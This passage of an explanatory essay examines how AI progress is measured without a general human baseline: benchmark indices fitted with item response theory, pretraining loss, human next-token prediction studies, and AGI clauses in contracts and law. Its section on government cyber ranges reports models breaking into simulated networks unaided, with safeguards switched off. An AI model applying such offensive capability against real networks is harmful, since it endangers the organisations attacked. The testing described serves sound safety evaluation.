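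When tasks are sampled at random, adding more tasks reduces the error of the average, just as adding more people does. If the gap between a model and people has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across tasks, 100 tasks give a standard error of 3 points, and 900 give 1 point. Adding more questions about the same few tasks doesn't help nearly as much, because the result still depends on which tasks were drawn.

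Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide important differences. One system might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails some trivial ones. They therefore propose measuring how success falls as tasks get harder, and count a system as more general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks. This requires a difficulty scale that works for both people and machines. The best-developed candidate is the time people take to complete a task, but among tasks that take them about 2 to 30 minutes, it hardly predicts which will be difficult for models.

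The larger gap in the proposal concerns Q. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample can only be representative of a particular range of tasks. Their definition gives a way to measure generality once someone has chosen that range and the weights, but no way to choose them.

Statisticians deal with a similar problem when they measure inflation. There is no natural list of everything a household might buy, so they choose a basket of goods, weight each one by how much households spend on it, publish the list and revise it from time to time. A pensioner's costs may rise faster than the index, but the index is still useful because everyone can see what is in it.

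A general human baseline could work in the same way, at least for short tasks that people can score. If ten people attempted each of 900 one-hour tasks, the work would take 9,000 hours. Researchers could assign each participant a random selection of the tasks, as *AI GameStore* did with its games. The result would apply to the chosen tasks and weights, and to the people tested. If the researchers also published the results for each task, a reader who cared more about nursing than programming could adjust the weights and see whether the conclusion changed.

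## How progress is tracked without a general baseline

Nobody has yet collected human results on a basket of tasks like that. Meanwhile, research groups rank AI models against one another, companies record how well their models predict text, and government testers check whether a model has a particular dangerous ability.

### Ranking models against one another

Two models may never have taken the same test, and a shared test is useless if both fail it completely or both get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to score exams. In its standard form, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

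P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

| θ − b | P with a = 1 | P with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

Nobody can observe θ or *b* directly, so a computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores fit the real ones. Suppose *a* is 1 throughout, and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must then be two units more difficult. If model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it is one unit more able than A, and its predicted score on the easy one is 88%.

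Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model with few results does little to connect one benchmark to another.

### Why the scale has no human mark

The formula uses only the difference between θ and *b*. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving *a*. So whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero and unit, as Anders Celsius did for temperature using the freezing and boiling points of water.

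Ho and colleagues set the zero point of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, though they admit that such a number isn't very informative by itself. In the public index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those. A score of 150 therefore means that a model is as good as GPT-5, and is unrelated to an IQ of 150.

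Researchers could try to include people by having volunteers take the same benchmarks, since psychologists developed item response theory for human test-takers. But the formula gives each test-taker a single ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which recommends the theory for AI benchmarks, lists this as an assumption.

Suppose a knowledge test has a difficulty of 3 and an object-counting test has a difficulty of 1, with *a* = 1 for both. A person who scores 27% on the first and 95% on the second has an ability of 2.0 according to the knowledge test and 3.9 according to the counting test. A model with an ability of 3.0 is above the person by the first estimate and below by the second. Fitting a single ability to both scores would give the person a value somewhere in between, depending on how many tests of each kind the index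 included.

The single number fits models much better. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things.

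To give the scale some meaning in human terms, they converted it into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's ability on their scale. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, fairly close to METR's own estimates. But the conversion also brings in every weakness of the time-horizon scale, and it still doesn't say how able a person is.

### What an index can show

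An index shows which models are ahead and how quickly the leaders are improving. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

Small leads mean little because the scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7, for example, falls within the 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer statistical method that gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between two models.

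The trend also depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

Evaluators have nevertheless started to use indices for large questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding did not require a human baseline because it compares Anthropic's models with the company's earlier ones.

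### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

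If a model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and proposed that developers adopt it as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

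Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that the model typically gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

How much of this is a true change of pace is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep drop even if the research had never sped up. I see no easy way to answer this objection with data from one company.

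Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving researchers a second company to check.

The measurements also have technical problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. Companies also use different tokens and training data, so their losses aren't directly comparable, and the trend within one company is more reliable than a ranking of companies.

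The larger limitation is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer example in GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

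In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. The loss broke sharply from its trend, but Epoch AI's index and MCI, the capability index in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss measures one token at a time, so it can't reflect that difference.

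### People lost at next-word prediction years ago

Unlike the index, loss could have a human baseline, because people can also predict text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues measured how well people do this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). Sixty people read passages from the web and guessed one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right.

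GPT-3 predicted 56% of tokens correctly. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from players' unfamiliarity with how models divide words, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

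Measuring human perplexity was harder, because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, 54 people saw two candidates for the next token and said how likely each was. Shlegeris and colleagues combined 1,640 answers into an estimate, assuming that everyone would assign the same probabilities. People again did worse than small models.

An earlier, widely cited estimate put human perplexity at about 12, far better than GPT-3's 20.5. But it came from a study in which people rated how human some sentences sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extrapolated far beyond them to the human level.

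Small language models outperformed people at next-token prediction, the task they were trained on, but this was almost no evidence of general ability. GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as the human players, yet it solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, most of which ordinary people could solve. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a good predictor may still plan badly, and that models may outperform people partly because they store more general knowledge than a person can.

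A human mark on the loss scale would therefore rank humans far below today's models, and it wouldn't show which human tasks those models can do. Nobody can reliably predict which ability will appear at which loss, so the scale is hard to interpret even without a human mark.

### Testing for one dangerous ability

Governments often want to know whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, and how cheaply, which is a narrower question than how it compares with people.

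The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

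Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, $50 would pay for half an hour of a security professional's time.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts is a small sample, but fairly informative. If the model's real success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹²), so the real rate is probably higher than 78%.

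AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result applies only to this network under those conditions. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

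That advice doesn't depend on how well a human hacker would have done. If the best professionals needed a month for Zero Energy, or could not break in at all, a company with a similar network would face the same risk from the model. A human baseline would instead help measure how much the model adds to what criminals can already do.

If a model breaks in during such a test, it has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The model may have failed because it had a poor harness or too little time, as the jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score after two changes of settings suggests. Testers therefore have to try much harder to rule out a danger than to demonstrate one.

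### "Human-level" too early and too late

Someone who waits for a system to reach "human level" before acting can act too early or too late. They act too early if they take a saturated test as the signal. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, for example, it could do little beyond the kinds of language task it had been trained for.

If human-level AI is defined as matching people at every ability, policies tied to its arrival will take effect too late. GPT-6 Astra does not meet that definition because it still counts objects badly, yet it can break into a hardened network by itself. A government that had tied its cyber defences to the arrival of human-level AI would not yet have deployed them.

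### Agreements that turn on AGI

The lack of a general baseline is most serious when money or legal duties depend on whether a system counts as AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new partnership terms under which any declaration of AGI by OpenAI "will now be verified by an independent expert panel". OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified AGI.

The clause leaves the decision to a panel, which is clearly better than letting one party decide. But the announcement didn't specify a test, so the panel would have had to choose one. A test based on OpenAI's charter would cover most economically valuable work, while one based on the ARC Prize Foundation's definition would measure how efficiently a system learns. OpenAI and the foundation drew different conclusions from the same ARC-AGI-3 result, and two panels of honest experts could disagree in the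 same way.

Pachocki's proposal, by contrast, names a measure. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, without reference to AGI, and commit not to cross a limit until its "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a particular milestone. An auditor could check whether a model's loss had crossed a limit, but someone would still have to judge whether the company had reached the milestone.

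Companies can work around a named measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same.

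Lawmakers have mostly avoided the word AGI by using quantities that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is simple to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, a better basis for limits than computing power alone.

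Forecasts need the same precision. If someone predicts "AGI by 2030" without specifying a test, they can choose the definition afterwards and will be hard to prove wrong. Khoja's forecast of scores on *A Definition of AGI* can be checked, although graders may differ by a few points. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was more useful, because by September anyone could see that it had been too low.
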